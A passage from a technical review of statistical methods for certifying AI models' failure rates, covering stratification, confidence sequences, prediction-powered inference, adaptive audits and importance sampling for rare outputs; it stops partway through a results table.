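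$$\Gamma = \max_{v} \; \min_{\sum_k w_k r_k \ge p_0} \; \sum_k v_k \, \mathrm{KL}(p_k \,\|\, r_k)$$

Here v<sub>k</sub> is the share of queries allocated to stratum k. KL is the relative entropy, the average amount one query adds to the log-likelihood ratio of the true rate p<sub>k</sub> to r<sub>k</sub>. The table applies the formula to the example's two strata at 95% confidence.

| Threshold p0 | Best share for the riskier stratum | Queries, proportional allocation | Queries, best allocation |
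|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 28% | 11,900 | 6,700 |
| 1% | 15% | 440 | 397 |
| 1%, for a model that never fails | 10% | 299 | 299 |

*Smallest possible average number of queries before a certificate.*

The best allocation saves 44% of queries when the threshold is 0.2%, but only 10% when it is 1%. The 0.2% threshold is less than twice the true failure rate of 0.109%, so the evaluator has to see many failures before reaching a verdict. As the threshold approaches the true rate, the best share of samples for the riskier stratum rises towards the 53% given by Neyman allocation, and the saving approaches a factor of three. Oversampling risky strata is therefore worthwhile mainly for models whose failure rates are close to the threshold.

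### What outside knowledge can do

The lower limit of 299 queries applies when the model could fail at rate p0 in every stratum. Ruling out this possibility can sharply reduce the number. If the evaluator knows that the large stratum fails at most 0.1% of the time, that stratum can contribute at most 0.09 percentage points to the overall rate. A model at the 1% threshold would then have to fail on at least 9.1% of prompts in the small stratum, and 32 clean queries there are enough to rule this out. With a cap of 0.5% on the large stratum, the number is 53. A cap of 1% or more saves no queries, because the model could still fail at a rate of 1% in every stratum.

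The 0.1% cap on the large stratum needs support from outside the test's query budget, because establishing it by sampling takes 2,995 clean queries, ten times as many as the whole test without strata. A cap is more plausible where a fixed rule produces the answers in that stratum, or where an earlier certificate covers a component that has not changed. In the second case, the two tests have to share the allowed error, and giving each 2.5% raises the number of queries from 32 to 39.

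Knowing the ratio between the failure rates also helps. If the small stratum fails at least ten times as often as the large one, an overall rate of 1% implies a rate of at least 5.3% in the small stratum, so 56 clean queries there are enough. Knowing only which stratum is riskier isn't enough, because the two rates could be nearly equal.

### Combining strata into one bound

The obvious method is to compute an upper bound U<sub>k</sub> for each stratum and add up the products w<sub>k</sub>U<sub>k</sub>. All the bounds have to hold at once, so each gets a smaller error level. The Šidák correction, which suits independent samples, sets this level to 1 - (1 - alpha)<sup>1/K</sup> for K strata, or 2.53% for two strata and an alpha of 5%.

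This method wastes many queries. After clean runs of 269 and 30 queries in the example, the summed bound is 2.4%, compared with 1.0% for the same queries without strata. With ten equal strata of 30 clean queries each, it is 16%. The sum allows for every stratum being as bad as its own data permit, although such bad luck in all of them at once is extremely improbable. The best allocation for a summed bound on a clean run is also different, with n<sub>k</sub> proportional to the square root of w<sub>k</sub>. Even with this allocation, certifying 1% in the two-stratum example takes about 585 clean queries.

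Spertus, Sridhar and Stark (2024), in *Sequential stratified inference for the mean*, combine the evidence before drawing a conclusion. Their method extends the betting games of the previous section. For each combination of rates r<sub>1</sub>, ..., r<sub>K</sub> that would put the overall rate at p0, the evaluator plays one game and carries the winnings from stratum to stratum, so the wealth from the separate strata multiplies. The evaluator issues a certificate once the smallest wealth over all these combinations reaches 1/alpha:

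$$\min_{\sum_k w_k r_k = p_0} \; \prod_k W_k(r_k) \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

As with a single failure rate, the error stays within alpha because the smallest wealth can never exceed the wealth in the game against the true rates. When the evaluator bets everything on acceptable outputs, W<sub>k</sub>(r<sub>k</sub>) after a clean run is (1 - r<sub>k</sub>)<sup>-n<sub>k</sub></sup>. With proportional allocation, the condition then holds at query 299, so multiplying the evidence removes the penalty for using strata.

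The evaluator may stop at any time and may use past results to decide which stratum to sample next, but must choose each stratum, like each bet, before seeing the result. Different combinations of rates are easiest to reject by sampling different strata, and a design that samples the best stratum for every combination can need up to K times as many queries. Spertus and colleagues therefore prefer a single rule for all combinations. They tried sampling the strata in turn, and a greedy rule that picks the stratum expected to add most to the smallest wealth. The two rules usually performed about equally well.

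Poorly chosen bets can make the test useless. Suppose every item in two equal strata has the value 0.55, and the evaluator wants to show that the overall average exceeds 0.5. The evaluator alternates between the strata and always multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.5(X - r), where X is the observed value and r is the hypothesised average of that stratum. In the game against the hypothesis that the strata average 1 and 0, the wealth then falls by about 1.2% with every pair of draws, so the test never succeeds, even though every draw is 0.55. Spertus and colleagues show that the evaluator can avoid this by adapting the bets to the hypothesis, for example by betting nothing in a stratum where the hypothesised average is not below the true one.

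This requires more computation. In simulated election audits with two strata of 200 ballots, they divided the combinations into bands and used the same bets within each band. With one band, the test reached the cap of 400 draws. With ten bands it took 92 draws on average, and with a hundred it took 57, while computing time rose from 0.3 to 20 seconds. Using 500 bands saved fewer than three more draws. In most of their simulations, the combined test needed fewer draws than summed bounds, even though they left out the multiplicity correction for the summed bounds, which made those bounds look better than any valid version would.

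### When pooling wins

The evaluator can instead ignore the strata in the analysis, draw prompts from the full distribution, and run one confidence sequence on the pooled results. Spertus and colleagues compared the two approaches for an idealised population in which all items within a stratum have the same value. Stratification reduced the sample size when the strata had very different values and the overall average was close to the threshold. Rare failures are nearly the opposite case, because more than 99% of the variance in the 90/10 example lies within the strata, where stratification cannot remove it.

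Hait compared pooling with the summed-bounds approach on published results for MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The task was to show that Llama-3-70B-Instruct beats Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a given mix of subjects. The stratified design kept a separate confidence sequence for each subject, at error level alpha/57, and added up their widths. The pooled design drew subjects at random in the required proportions.

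| Mix of subjects | 57 separate sequences, best allocation | One pooled sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each subject | 30,385 | 305 |
| Weight by number of questions | 23,985 | 305 |
| Extra weight for scientific subjects | 27,585 | 305 |

*Median number of comparisons, each requiring one run of both models.*

Pooling reduced the number of comparisons by about 99%. Theory predicts a saving of this kind, because J equal strata with separate sequences need at least about J times as many observations to detect the same difference. The choice of allocation mattered far less. When subjects were weighted by number of questions, sampling in proportion to the weights took 25,485 comparisons and sampling equal numbers per subject took 33,085. Neyman allocation, which is best for estimation, took 32,585, almost as many as equal allocation.

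The 99% results from requiring 57 separate guarantees, so it is weak evidence about stratified sampling in general. Hait did not test the combined method of Spertus and colleagues and notes that it may be much more efficient than the summed bounds. Separate guarantees are worthwhile when someone needs them. For instance, if a driving certificate has separate bounds for clear weather and heavy rain, a buyer in a rainy region can recalculate the overall bound with more weight on heavy rain.

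An evaluator who can list the relevant mixes in advance can use fewer comparisons. Hait drew one stream of questions, tested all three mixes on it, and declared a winner only when one model won under every mix. Each test can use the full alpha, because the verdict can be false only if the model passes the test for a mix it should have failed. This took a median of 285 comparisons, with sampling shares tuned on the full data, against 185 to 205 for a single mix under the same monitoring schedule. An evaluator could use the same approach to certify a model for several groups of users at once.

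### Learning the strata during the test

All of these methods assume strata that the evaluator defined beforehand. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cer-Eval*, present an algorithm that looks for them during the evaluation. It estimates a model's average score to within a chosen error ε, with a probability of error of at most δ. After an initial batch, it repeats four steps:

1. It divides the questions into groups. A nearest-neighbour classifier assigns each question to a group according to the result on the most similar evaluated question, with similarity measured on numerical representations of the text.
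2. It calculates the average score and an interval for each group, taking the variance within the group into account.
3. It picks the group in which another result would narrow the overall interval most.
4. It evaluates a new question from that group, and stops once the overall interval is narrow enough.

The supporting theory has two parts. Without any knowledge of strata, a sequential evaluation needs a number of test questions of order

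$$n \sim \frac{\ln(1/\delta) + \ln\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

and no algorithm can improve on this order for all models and tasks. If the evaluator already has a suitable division into K groups with score variances v<sub>k</sub>, a fraction ρ of that number is enough, where

$$\rho = O\left(\ln(K+1)\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\{v_k, \varepsilon^{2/3}\}\right)$$

In a suitable division, the groups are large relative to their variance. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the groups split them into K equal bands, ρ is of order ln(K + 1)/K, so using more groups reduces the number of questions needed.

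Wang and colleagues tested the algorithm on GPT-4o and three smaller models. They compared it with evaluating the full dataset, which for MMLU gives an error of about 1 percentage point. When they accepted an error 1.5 times as large, the algorithm saved 30% to 40% of the questions on MMLU and on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, but only 10% on AlpacaEval, which compares written answers. When they required the same error as the full dataset, it saved 5% to 10% on MMLU and MATH. Part of the gain comes from using the variance, even without stratification, since the algorithm still saved about 20% at an error of 0.02 in a simulation with only one group.

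The intervals are too wide for certifying rare failures. With a single group and a δ of 5%, the formula requires roughly 14,000 results with no failures before the interval's upper end falls below 1%, while a Clopper-Pearson plan requires 299.

*CELEUS*, which proposes a competing method, raises the more basic objection that Cer-Eval's proof covers a fixed partition, but its algorithm forms the groups from the same results it then uses to calculate the intervals. A nearest-neighbour classifier places every question it was trained on according to that question's own result. This puts correct answers together and wrong answers together, so the groups can look uniform even if the text of a question has no bearing on the outcome. The measured variance is then too small, which makes the interval too narrow.

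To check whether this matters, the *CELEUS* researchers ran 50 batches of 1,000 simulated evaluations on a synthetic test, stopping each evaluation when the interval was 0.05 wide. Cer-Eval's interval missed the true score in 16.1% of cases, more than three times the permitted 5%. The methods based on e-processes missed it in 2.1% to 3.0%. Wang and colleagues had observed no misses in their own experiments, but they repeated each simulated scenario only 20 times, so their result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 14%. The synthetic test was designed to expose the weakness, so 16.1% is not an estimate of how often Cer-Eval errs on real benchmarks. *CELEUS* limits its objection to what the proof covers and does not rule out that some adaptive partition could be valid.

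An evaluator can avoid the problem by learning the strata from one batch of prompts, fixing those strata, and then drawing fresh prompts for the certificate. The first batch adds to the total number of queries. If the model never fails, that batch doesn't save any queries later, because the certificate still needs 299 fresh queries without a failure at a threshold of 1%, whatever the strata.

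## Cheap predictions and active choice of prompts

An evaluator who sorts prompts into strata is already making a rough prediction that the model fails more often on one group than on another. The evaluator can also predict the outcome of each prompt separately, using a classifier, a smaller model or the records of earlier models. The evaluator then obtains true labels for a few outputs and uses the prediction errors on those outputs to correct the average prediction.

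### Correcting predictions with a few labels

The evaluator starts with a pool of N prompts drawn from D. Let z<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the model fails on prompt i and 0 otherwise, and let g<sub>i</sub> be a cheap prediction of z<sub>i</sub>. The evaluator picks one prompt I at random, choosing prompt i with probability π<sub>i</sub>, and pays for its true label. The estimated failure rate in the pool is

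$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{z_I - g_I}{N\pi_I}$$

The first term is the average prediction. The second is the prediction error on the chosen prompt, divided by N times the probability of choosing it. A prompt that is half as likely to come up therefore counts twice as much when it does. On average, the second term equals

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i \cdot \frac{z_i - g_i}{N\pi_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

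The predictions cancel in expectation, leaving the pool's true failure rate, so the estimate is unbiased even if every prediction is wrong. The evaluator only has to fix the predictions and selection probabilities before seeing each label, and give every prompt some chance of selection. The predictions and probabilities can change between draws in response to earlier results. With several draws, the evaluator averages the estimates.

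Bad predictions do increase the variance, which for a single draw is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(z_i - g_i)^2}{\pi_i} - \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i - g_i)\right)^2$$

If all prompts are equally likely, this is the variance of the prediction errors. Without predictions, it would be the variance of the outcomes.

For example, a classifier flags 300 of 10,000 outputs as failures, or 3%. A person labels 500 outputs chosen at random. The classifier flagged 20 of these, but only 6 are real failures, and it missed 2 other failures. With 14 false alarms and 2 misses, the average correction is (2 - 14)/500, or -2.4 percentage points. Adding this to 3% gives a corrected estimate of 0.6%. The labels alone give 8/500, or 1.6%. The corrected estimate is lower because flagged outputs make up 4% of the sample but only 3% of the pool.

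The correction makes this estimate less precise, though. The classifier is wrong on 16 of the 500 outputs, while the model fails on only 8, so the errors have about twice the variance of the labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues developed this kind of correction into a general method in 2023 and called it prediction-powered inference. A later version, PPI++, gives the predictions an adjustable weight λ:

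$$\hat{p} = \bar{z}_{\text{labelled}} - \lambda\left(\bar{g}_{\text{labelled}} - \bar{g}_{\text{pool}}\right)$$

where the bars denote averages. A λ of 1 applies the full correction, and a λ of 0 ignores the predictions. The best value is the covariance of predictions and outcomes divided by the variance of the predictions. In the example it is about 0.3, which gives an estimate of 1.3% and a variance about a fifth lower than that of the labels alone.

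Kilian, Cortinovis and Caron, in *Anytime-valid, Bayes-assisted, Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance at the best λ. With n labelled outputs, N unlabelled ones and a correlation ρ between predictions and outcomes, it is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left[1 - \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\rho^2\right]$$

When the pool is large, the predictions therefore save a share ρ² of the labels. This share is 81% at a correlation of 0.9, 25% at 0.5, and zero for an uninformative predictor.

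The evaluator can also use the predictions to form strata, grouping outputs with similar scores. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested whether a correction still helps after that. With w<sub>h</sub> as the share of the pool in stratum h, the combined estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \sum_h w_h \left[\bar{z}_h + \lambda_h\left(\bar{g}_{h,\text{pool}} - \bar{g}_{h,\text{labelled}}\right)\right]$$

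Liu and colleagues replayed human judgments from three datasets of preferences between responses and from 19 question-answering systems. With ten score strata, the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1% to 5% in their main comparisons. Strata and correction mostly use the same information, so grouping similar scores leaves little to correct. They recommend starting with proportional sampling within score strata and a plain weighted average of the human labels, which needs no fitted correction.

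Liu and colleagues also tried using a first batch of labels to decide where to collect the rest. On the question-answering data, a cautious version of this method lowered the estimation error for 17 of 19 systems. But when they pooled both batches, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. A certificate based on such an interval could be wrong more often than its stated error level allows, even though the estimate had become more accurate.

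The original method fixes the number of labels in advance. Kilian and colleagues extend it to confidence sequences. They also allow a prior belief that the predictor is accurate, which narrows the interval if the data are consistent with it and widens the interval otherwise. Their guarantee is asymptotic, so the error level is reliable only with enough labels. They also describe an exact method by Csillag and colleagues, which uses e-values and requires every incoming item to have a positive chance of being labelled.

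Asymptotic intervals are risky when failures are rare, because their width depends on the observed prediction errors. If a classifier predicts no failures and the first 50 labels show none, the observed errors are all zero and the interval has zero width. The interval would then exclude a failure rate of 1%, although a model with that rate has a 61% chance of producing 50 clean labels.

### Choosing prompts with the help of earlier models

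According to the variance formula, the best probabilities for selecting prompts to label are proportional to the size of the prediction error, |z<sub>i</sub> - g<sub>i</sub>|. The evaluator doesn't know this error in advance, but if g<sub>i</sub> is an accurate probability of failure, the evaluator can use the error's typical size, √(g<sub>i</sub>(1 - g<sub>i</sub>)), instead. This is Neyman allocation with every prompt as its own stratum. A prompt with a 50% chance of failure is then about five times as likely to be selected as one with a 1% chance.

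Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, use this idea in a method called Factorized Active Querying. It predicts how a new model will do on each question from the results of earlier models. Each model i has a list of numbers u<sub>i</sub> that represents its abilities, and each question j has a list v<sub>j</sub> that represents what the question demands. The predicted probability of a correct answer is

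$$\Pr(\text{model } i \text{ answers question } j \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u_i \cdot v_j}}$$

The method learns both lists from past results. It first assumes that a new model has the average abilities of the earlier ones, then updates this estimate after each answer. Early in the test, it favours questions that reveal most about the new model's abilities. Later it favours questions with uncertain outcomes, using the square-root rule. A small uniform component, 5% by default, gives every question some chance of being chosen.

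Wu and colleagues tested the method on public results for about 4,400 models, using the older half as history and the newer half as test cases. With complete histories, the method was as precise as uniform sampling with four to five times as many questions. On MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 multiple-choice questions, 1,500 queries gave the same precision as about 7,500 uniform ones. The advantage over the best competing method was 1.8- to 2.4-fold. The 95% intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. When only 0.1% of the past results were available, the advantage was small. On a new benchmark with no history of its own, predictions transferred from MMLU-Pro gave at most a 1.32-fold gain over uniform sampling.

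The predictions don't depend on the new model's outputs, so this method saves model runs as well as labels. That makes it attractive for agents, whose runs are expensive, but it needs many earlier models tested on the same tasks. Wu and colleagues use extra queries to tune the method with held-out models, and they expect to reuse that tuning across many evaluations.

The result applies to a fixed set of questions, and the intervals rely on a normal approximation. A simple bound without that approximation was useless in the paper's setting because, with 1,200 labels, it extended 157 percentage points to either side of the estimate.

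The approximation is least reliable when the model fails on prompts that look safe. As an extreme case, suppose a model fails on 1% of the questions but was predicted to answer all of those correctly. If the evaluator samples them at 5% of the uniform rate, each draw has a 0.05% chance of being a failure, and there is a 55% chance that 1,200 draws include none. A uniform sample of the same size would almost certainly include some.

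### CELEUS

*CELEUS* replaces the normal approximation with e-processes. After each label, it combines the true outcomes found so far with predictions for the remaining prompts, then adds the weighted prediction error on the newly labeled prompt. By default, each remaining prompt keeps at least 40% of the probability it would have under uniform selection, which limits the weights.

In the main experiments, the predictions come from the tested model's own uncertainty. A second model, called a surrogate, has 7 or 8 billion parameters and answers the same questions. Its disagreements with the tested model help determine which prompts to label. The table gives the median number of labels needed to reach an interval five percentage points wide. The SST-2 task is to classify film reviews by sentiment, and the AG News task is to classify news articles by topic.

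| Pool | Prompts in pool | Standard e-process | *CELEUS* without predictions | Full *CELEUS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method needs 54% to 62% fewer labels than the standard e-process. Most of this reduction comes from constructing the interval differently, since the version that samples uniformly and uses no predictions already needs 37% to 46% fewer. According to the paper's introduction, surrogate models give a further reduction of 10% to 23%. The counts in the table imply further reductions of 18%, 37% and 30%, but these combine the effects of the predictions and the guided choice of prompts.

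These savings are in labels only. *CELEUS* needs the tested model's output on every prompt in the pool before choosing any to label, whereas the standard test needs outputs only for the prompts it labels. On SST-2, *CELEUS* saves 3,733 labels but requires 61,332 more model runs, or about 16 per label saved. The ratio is about 22 for MMLU and 12 for AG News. These figures exclude the surrogate's runs. The method is therefore worth using if a person has to label the outputs and the model is cheap to run, or if the outputs already exist. If each agent run cost $0.74, a label would have to cost at least $9 to $16, depending on the ratio, for the method to save money.

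One experiment measured the toxicity of free-form text on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.047 over 99,442 prompts. *CELEUS* needed 529 labels, 29% fewer than the standard e-process. The researchers had chosen the minimum selection probability after trying five values on the same prompts, so the result may be too favourable. The final interval was 0.05 wide, about the size of the average.

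### Why uniform sampling sometimes wins

Hsu and Shekhar combined the predictions of Wu and colleagues with confidence sequences and tested several rules for choosing questions. No rule was best in every case, and uniform sampling sometimes beat the adaptive rules. Hsu and Shekhar attributed this to wrong predictions and very small selection probabilities.

Wrong predictions do the most harm in a construction based on likelihood ratios, which compares the probability of each result under the predictions with its probability under a candidate failure rate. When the predictions are correct, this construction accumulates evidence at least as fast on average as any other valid one using the same selection rule. Errors in the predictions reduce the average evidence from each query by the relative entropy between the true and predicted probabilities. If a prompt fails 10% of the time but the prediction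 is 0.1%, the loss is 0.37 on the log scale. A query that finds no failure adds at most 0.01 at a threshold of 1%, so it can take about 36 of them to make up for that loss.

The evaluator can instead bet on the corrected estimate from the start of this section. Wrong predictions only increase its variance, but small selection probabilities severely limit the bets. Suppose all predictions are zero and the least likely prompt is selected with one twentieth of its probability under uniform sampling. A failure on that prompt would produce an estimate of 20, or 2,000%, and the bet must be small enough that this result wouldn't make the wealth negative. At a threshold of 1%, each clean query can then increase the wealth by only 0.05% instead of 1%, so reaching a wealth of 20 takes about 5,990 clean queries instead of 299.

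The second effect appeared in simulations with 500 questions, even when Hsu and Shekhar gave the method the true probability of a correct answer to every question. Betting did much worse with an adaptive rule than with uniform sampling. One of their two settings resembles certification, with an average failure rate of about 1.4%. When nearly all questions have similarly low failure rates, an adaptive rule can gain little by preferring some over others. With predictions learned from earlier models, betting with uniform sampling was competitive in all five settings, including those where the new model differed strongly from its predecessors.

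The evidence is limited, because each result with learned predictions averages only 16 runs, and Hsu and Shekhar say that the simplified confidence sequence they ran is not valid in general. But the results help explain why the large savings reported by Wu and colleagues may not carry over to certificates. A normal approximation uses the typical size of the weights, while a finite-sample guarantee must also allow for the largest weight.

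### What remains at low failure rates

*CELEUS* first bounds the failure rate in the pool, then allows for the difference between the pool and the distribution D. It takes this allowance from Hoeffding's inequality:

$$\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha_2)}{2N}}$$

where α<sub>2</sub> is the share of the error level set aside for this step. With 10,000 prompts and an α<sub>2</sub> of 1%, Δ is 1.6 percentage points, which is more than the entire threshold in a 1% certificate. Extra labels do not reduce it, because it depends only on the size of the pool. Bringing it down to 0.1 points takes about 2.6 million prompts, and the model has to run on all of them.

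An exact binomial bound would be much tighter here. If the pool of 10,000 contains no more than about 75 failures, the evaluator can conclude with 99% confidence that the failure rate under D is below 1%. Showing that the pool meets this limit, with the remaining 4% error, takes about 400 clean labels on uniformly chosen prompts, which is still more than 299. An evaluator who labels prompts chosen uniformly from the pool could skip the two steps, since these prompts are themselves independent draws from D.

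Predictions also save a smaller share of labels as failures become rarer. For a classifier that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs, correction with the best λ and a large pool saves 69% of the labels if the model fails 10% of the time, 35% at a failure rate of 1%, and only 6% at 0.1%. At the lowest rate, the classifier raises more than twelve false alarms for each failure it catches, so its flags correlate only weakly with failures.

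Choosing which outputs to label works better than correction for this classifier. If the evaluator treats flagged and unflagged outputs as two strata, Neyman allocation reduces the variance by the factor

$$\left(\sqrt{s f} + \sqrt{(1-s)(1-f)}\right)^2$$

where s is the share of failures caught and f the share of acceptable outputs wrongly flagged. The failure rate cancels out. The factor is 0.29 for this classifier, so the evaluator saves 71% of the labels at any failure rate, by spending about 17% of them on flagged outputs. The evaluator needs to know s and f roughly to set this allocation, and the saving applies to estimating the failure rate, not to certifying a model that shows no failures.

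The zero-failure minimum still applies to labels, because a model's failures may be unrelated to the predictions. For a threshold of 1%, the evaluator needs at least 299 clean labels, whichever outputs they come from. A predictor that misses the rare failures saves no labels, because the evaluator has to look for those failures among the outputs predicted to be safe.

To get below that number, the evaluator has to assume something about the predictor. Suppose the predictor is a classifier known to catch at least 80% of the model's failures, and the threshold is a failure rate of 0.1%. A model at the threshold would then produce a flagged failure on at least 0.08% of runs. The evaluator can run the model 3,744 times and label only the flagged outputs, which number about 37 if the classifier flags 1% of them. If none is a real failure, the model passes at 95% confidence. This cuts the labels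 from 2,995 to about 37 but takes 25% more model runs. The 80% also has to hold for the model under test, and a rate measured on an older model's failures may not carry over.

### Audits that search for failures

Many evaluators pick test cases as they go, follow up on suspicious results and stop when they have seen enough. They often have no record of how likely they were to choose each test case, so they cannot weight the results to estimate an average failure rate. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) ask what such an audit can still prove.

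They define a failure mode as a group of prompts that makes up at least a share ε of the distribution and on which the model's average score is below a required level. At each step, the auditor chooses a group, draws a prompt from it at random and scores the answer. The audit tests two opposed hypotheses:

- **The model's null hypothesis** is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it shows that the model is not robust.
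- **The auditor's null hypothesis** is that the auditor's strategy will have found a failure mode by step m and will keep sampling from failing groups after that. Rejecting it means that the model has passed this particular audit.

Each hypothesis has its own e-process, and the audit ends when either e-process reaches 1/alpha. Each test can use the full alpha because the hypotheses cannot both be true, since no strategy can find a failure mode that does not exist. Both are false when the model has a failure mode but the auditor is too weak to find it. The model then passes, and this is not a statistical error.

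Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass certifies the model only if the strategy is asymptotically consistent, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the groups the auditor selects eventually have average scores below the required level. Random sampling combined with a suitable learning method can satisfy this condition. Even then, passing is equivalent to robustness only in the limit as the search budget m goes to infinity. The theorem does not specify a sufficient budget for a particular model.

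They also prove that no valid test can usefully reject the auditor's hypothesis before step m. Until then the auditor might still find a failure mode, so the earlier results cannot refute the hypothesis. Only results from step m onwards count towards a pass. To certify a failure rate below 1% in every group, the auditor would need at least 299 clean results after the search, by the same calculation as for an ordinary certificate.

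Finding a failure can be much faster. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated a model that did badly on GPQA chemistry questions. An auditor who already knew the weak group could reject the model after 15 to 25 observations. An automated auditor that retrained its predictor after every label found the weakness more often than sampling plans fixed in advance. The fixed plans often passed the degraded model, a result the researchers call mathematically correct but easy to misread as evidence of robustness.

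They then audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The automated auditor was not given the categories, yet it sampled the weak ones more often. The audit required 83% agreement, and a failure mode had to cover at least 5% of cases. The experiments therefore support adaptive search as a quick way to reject a system with large weak spots, but they involved failure rates far above those in a 1% certificate.

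## Importance sampling and splitting for rare failures

Importance sampling finds failures and also estimates how common they are, which most audits that search for failures do not do. The evaluator samples from a proposal distribution that produces failures more often than the model's own distribution, and calculates each sample's probability under both. Each failure is then weighted by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the proposal, which corrects the average for the oversampling. Splitting samples from the model's own distribution, but copies partial outputs that seem likely to end in failure.

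### The weighted estimate

Let P(y) be the probability of a sample y under the real distribution and Q(y) its probability under the proposal. The sample can be a prompt or an output. As before, J(y) is 1 if the sample leads to a failure and 0 otherwise. The importance weight is P(y)/Q(y), and with n draws from the proposal, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}\, J(y_i)$$

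If the proposal makes a particular failure a thousand times as likely, that failure counts one thousandth as much. The average of a single term is

$$\sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,J(y) = \sum_y P(y)\,J(y) = p$$

The proposal distribution Q cancels in the expectation of the weighted estimate, so the estimate is unbiased for any proposal that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing. Oversampling a risky stratum is a simple case in which all samples from the same stratum get the same weight.

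The choice of proposal determines the variance, which Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split into two parts. Let r be the share of proposal samples that fail, and let v be the variance of the weights among those failures, divided by the square of their average weight. Then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p})}{p^2} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{v}{r}\right]$$

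The term with 1 - r is large when failures are scarce, and the term with v is large when their weights are unequal. In plain sampling, all weights are 1, so v is zero and r equals p.

The ideal proposal is Q(y) = P(y)J(y)/p. It produces only failures, in the same proportions as the real distribution, so r is 1, v is 0 and the variance is zero. Every weight equals p, so a single sample gives p exactly. But using this proposal requires already knowing p, so the evaluator looks for one that comes close to it.

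Suppose the failure rate is one in 10,000 and the evaluator wants a relative standard error of 10%, which is a relative variance of 0.01. Plain sampling needs about a million samples, of which about 100 are failures. If half of the proposal's samples are failures, and these occur in the same relative proportions as under the original distribution, the expression in brackets equals 1 and 100 samples are enough. About 50 of them fail, each with a weight of 0.0002, so the estimate is about 50 × 0.0002/100 = 0.0001. The table shows how many more samples a worse proposal needs.

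| Share of proposal samples that fail | Equal weights (v = 0) | v = 1 | v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 300 | 2,100 |
| 10% | 900 | 1,900 | 10,900 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 19,900 | 109,900 |

*Samples needed for a relative standard error of 10%.*

Making failures frequent is often easier than keeping their weights equal. The weight of a text is the product, over its tokens, of the original model's probability divided by the proposal's. If the original model gives each of 100 tokens a probability 5% higher than the proposal does, the weight is 1.05<sup>100</sup>, or about 130. If each probability is 5% lower, the weight is 0.006. Small differences per token can therefore make the estimate unreliable for long outputs.

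### Sampling prompts or sampling outputs

An evaluator can apply the method to prompts, looking for those on which the model fails, or to the outputs for one fixed prompt x. The second use gives q(x), the probability that the model fails on that prompt.

Sampling over prompts requires a prompt distribution with known probabilities, such as a template with randomly filled slots. The evaluator may not need access to the model's internals, but the best-tested methods use its gradients, which show how a change to the prompt would affect the output. Sampling over outputs requires the probability that the original model assigns to every token of a text sampled from the proposal. The evaluator usually also needs the model's weights or internal activations to build the proposal. Someone who can only send prompts and read outputs therefore can't use sampling over outputs.

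The two versions also reduce different parts of the variance in an estimate of the overall failure rate p. Better sampling of outputs reduces the prediction variance but not the data variance, which comes from the choice of prompts. If a model always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others, the evaluator needs about a million prompts for a relative standard error of 10%, however efficiently they sample the outputs.

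### Rare outputs of small models

Wu and Hilton (2024) began work on this problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, where they sampled over prompts. They studied three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They counted it as a harmless stand-in for failure when the model ranked one particular token as the most probable next token. Each of their eight prompt distributions drew the tokens of a prompt independently, for instance from English words or Python code.

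The true rates came from running about 4.3 billion random prompts for each model and distribution. The targets were up to 256 tokens whose measured rates fell between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had a budget of roughly 65,000 model calls, so few that plain sampling would almost never produce the target token.

Two of the four methods used importance sampling, guided by gradients. One adjusts each position in the prompt separately, favouring tokens that on average raise the model's score for the target token. The other takes a random walk through complete prompts, changing one token at a time, so that it visits prompts in proportion to

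$$Q(x) \propto P(x)\, e^{M_t(x)/T}$$

where M<sub>t</sub>(x) is the model's score for the target token t, and T controls how strongly the walk favours high scores.

The other two methods, called activation extrapolation, run the model on ordinary prompts instead of searching for failures. They fit a distribution to the model's internal values and calculate what fraction of that distribution would produce the target token. The simpler method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other divides the activations just before the output into two parts and treats them as independent. Pairing every example of one part with every example of the other turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

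The table shows Wu and Hilton's squared errors, measured on a logarithmic scale, as typical error factors. A factor of 10 means an estimate is ten times too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Extrapolation, two independent parts | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
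| Extrapolation, bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |

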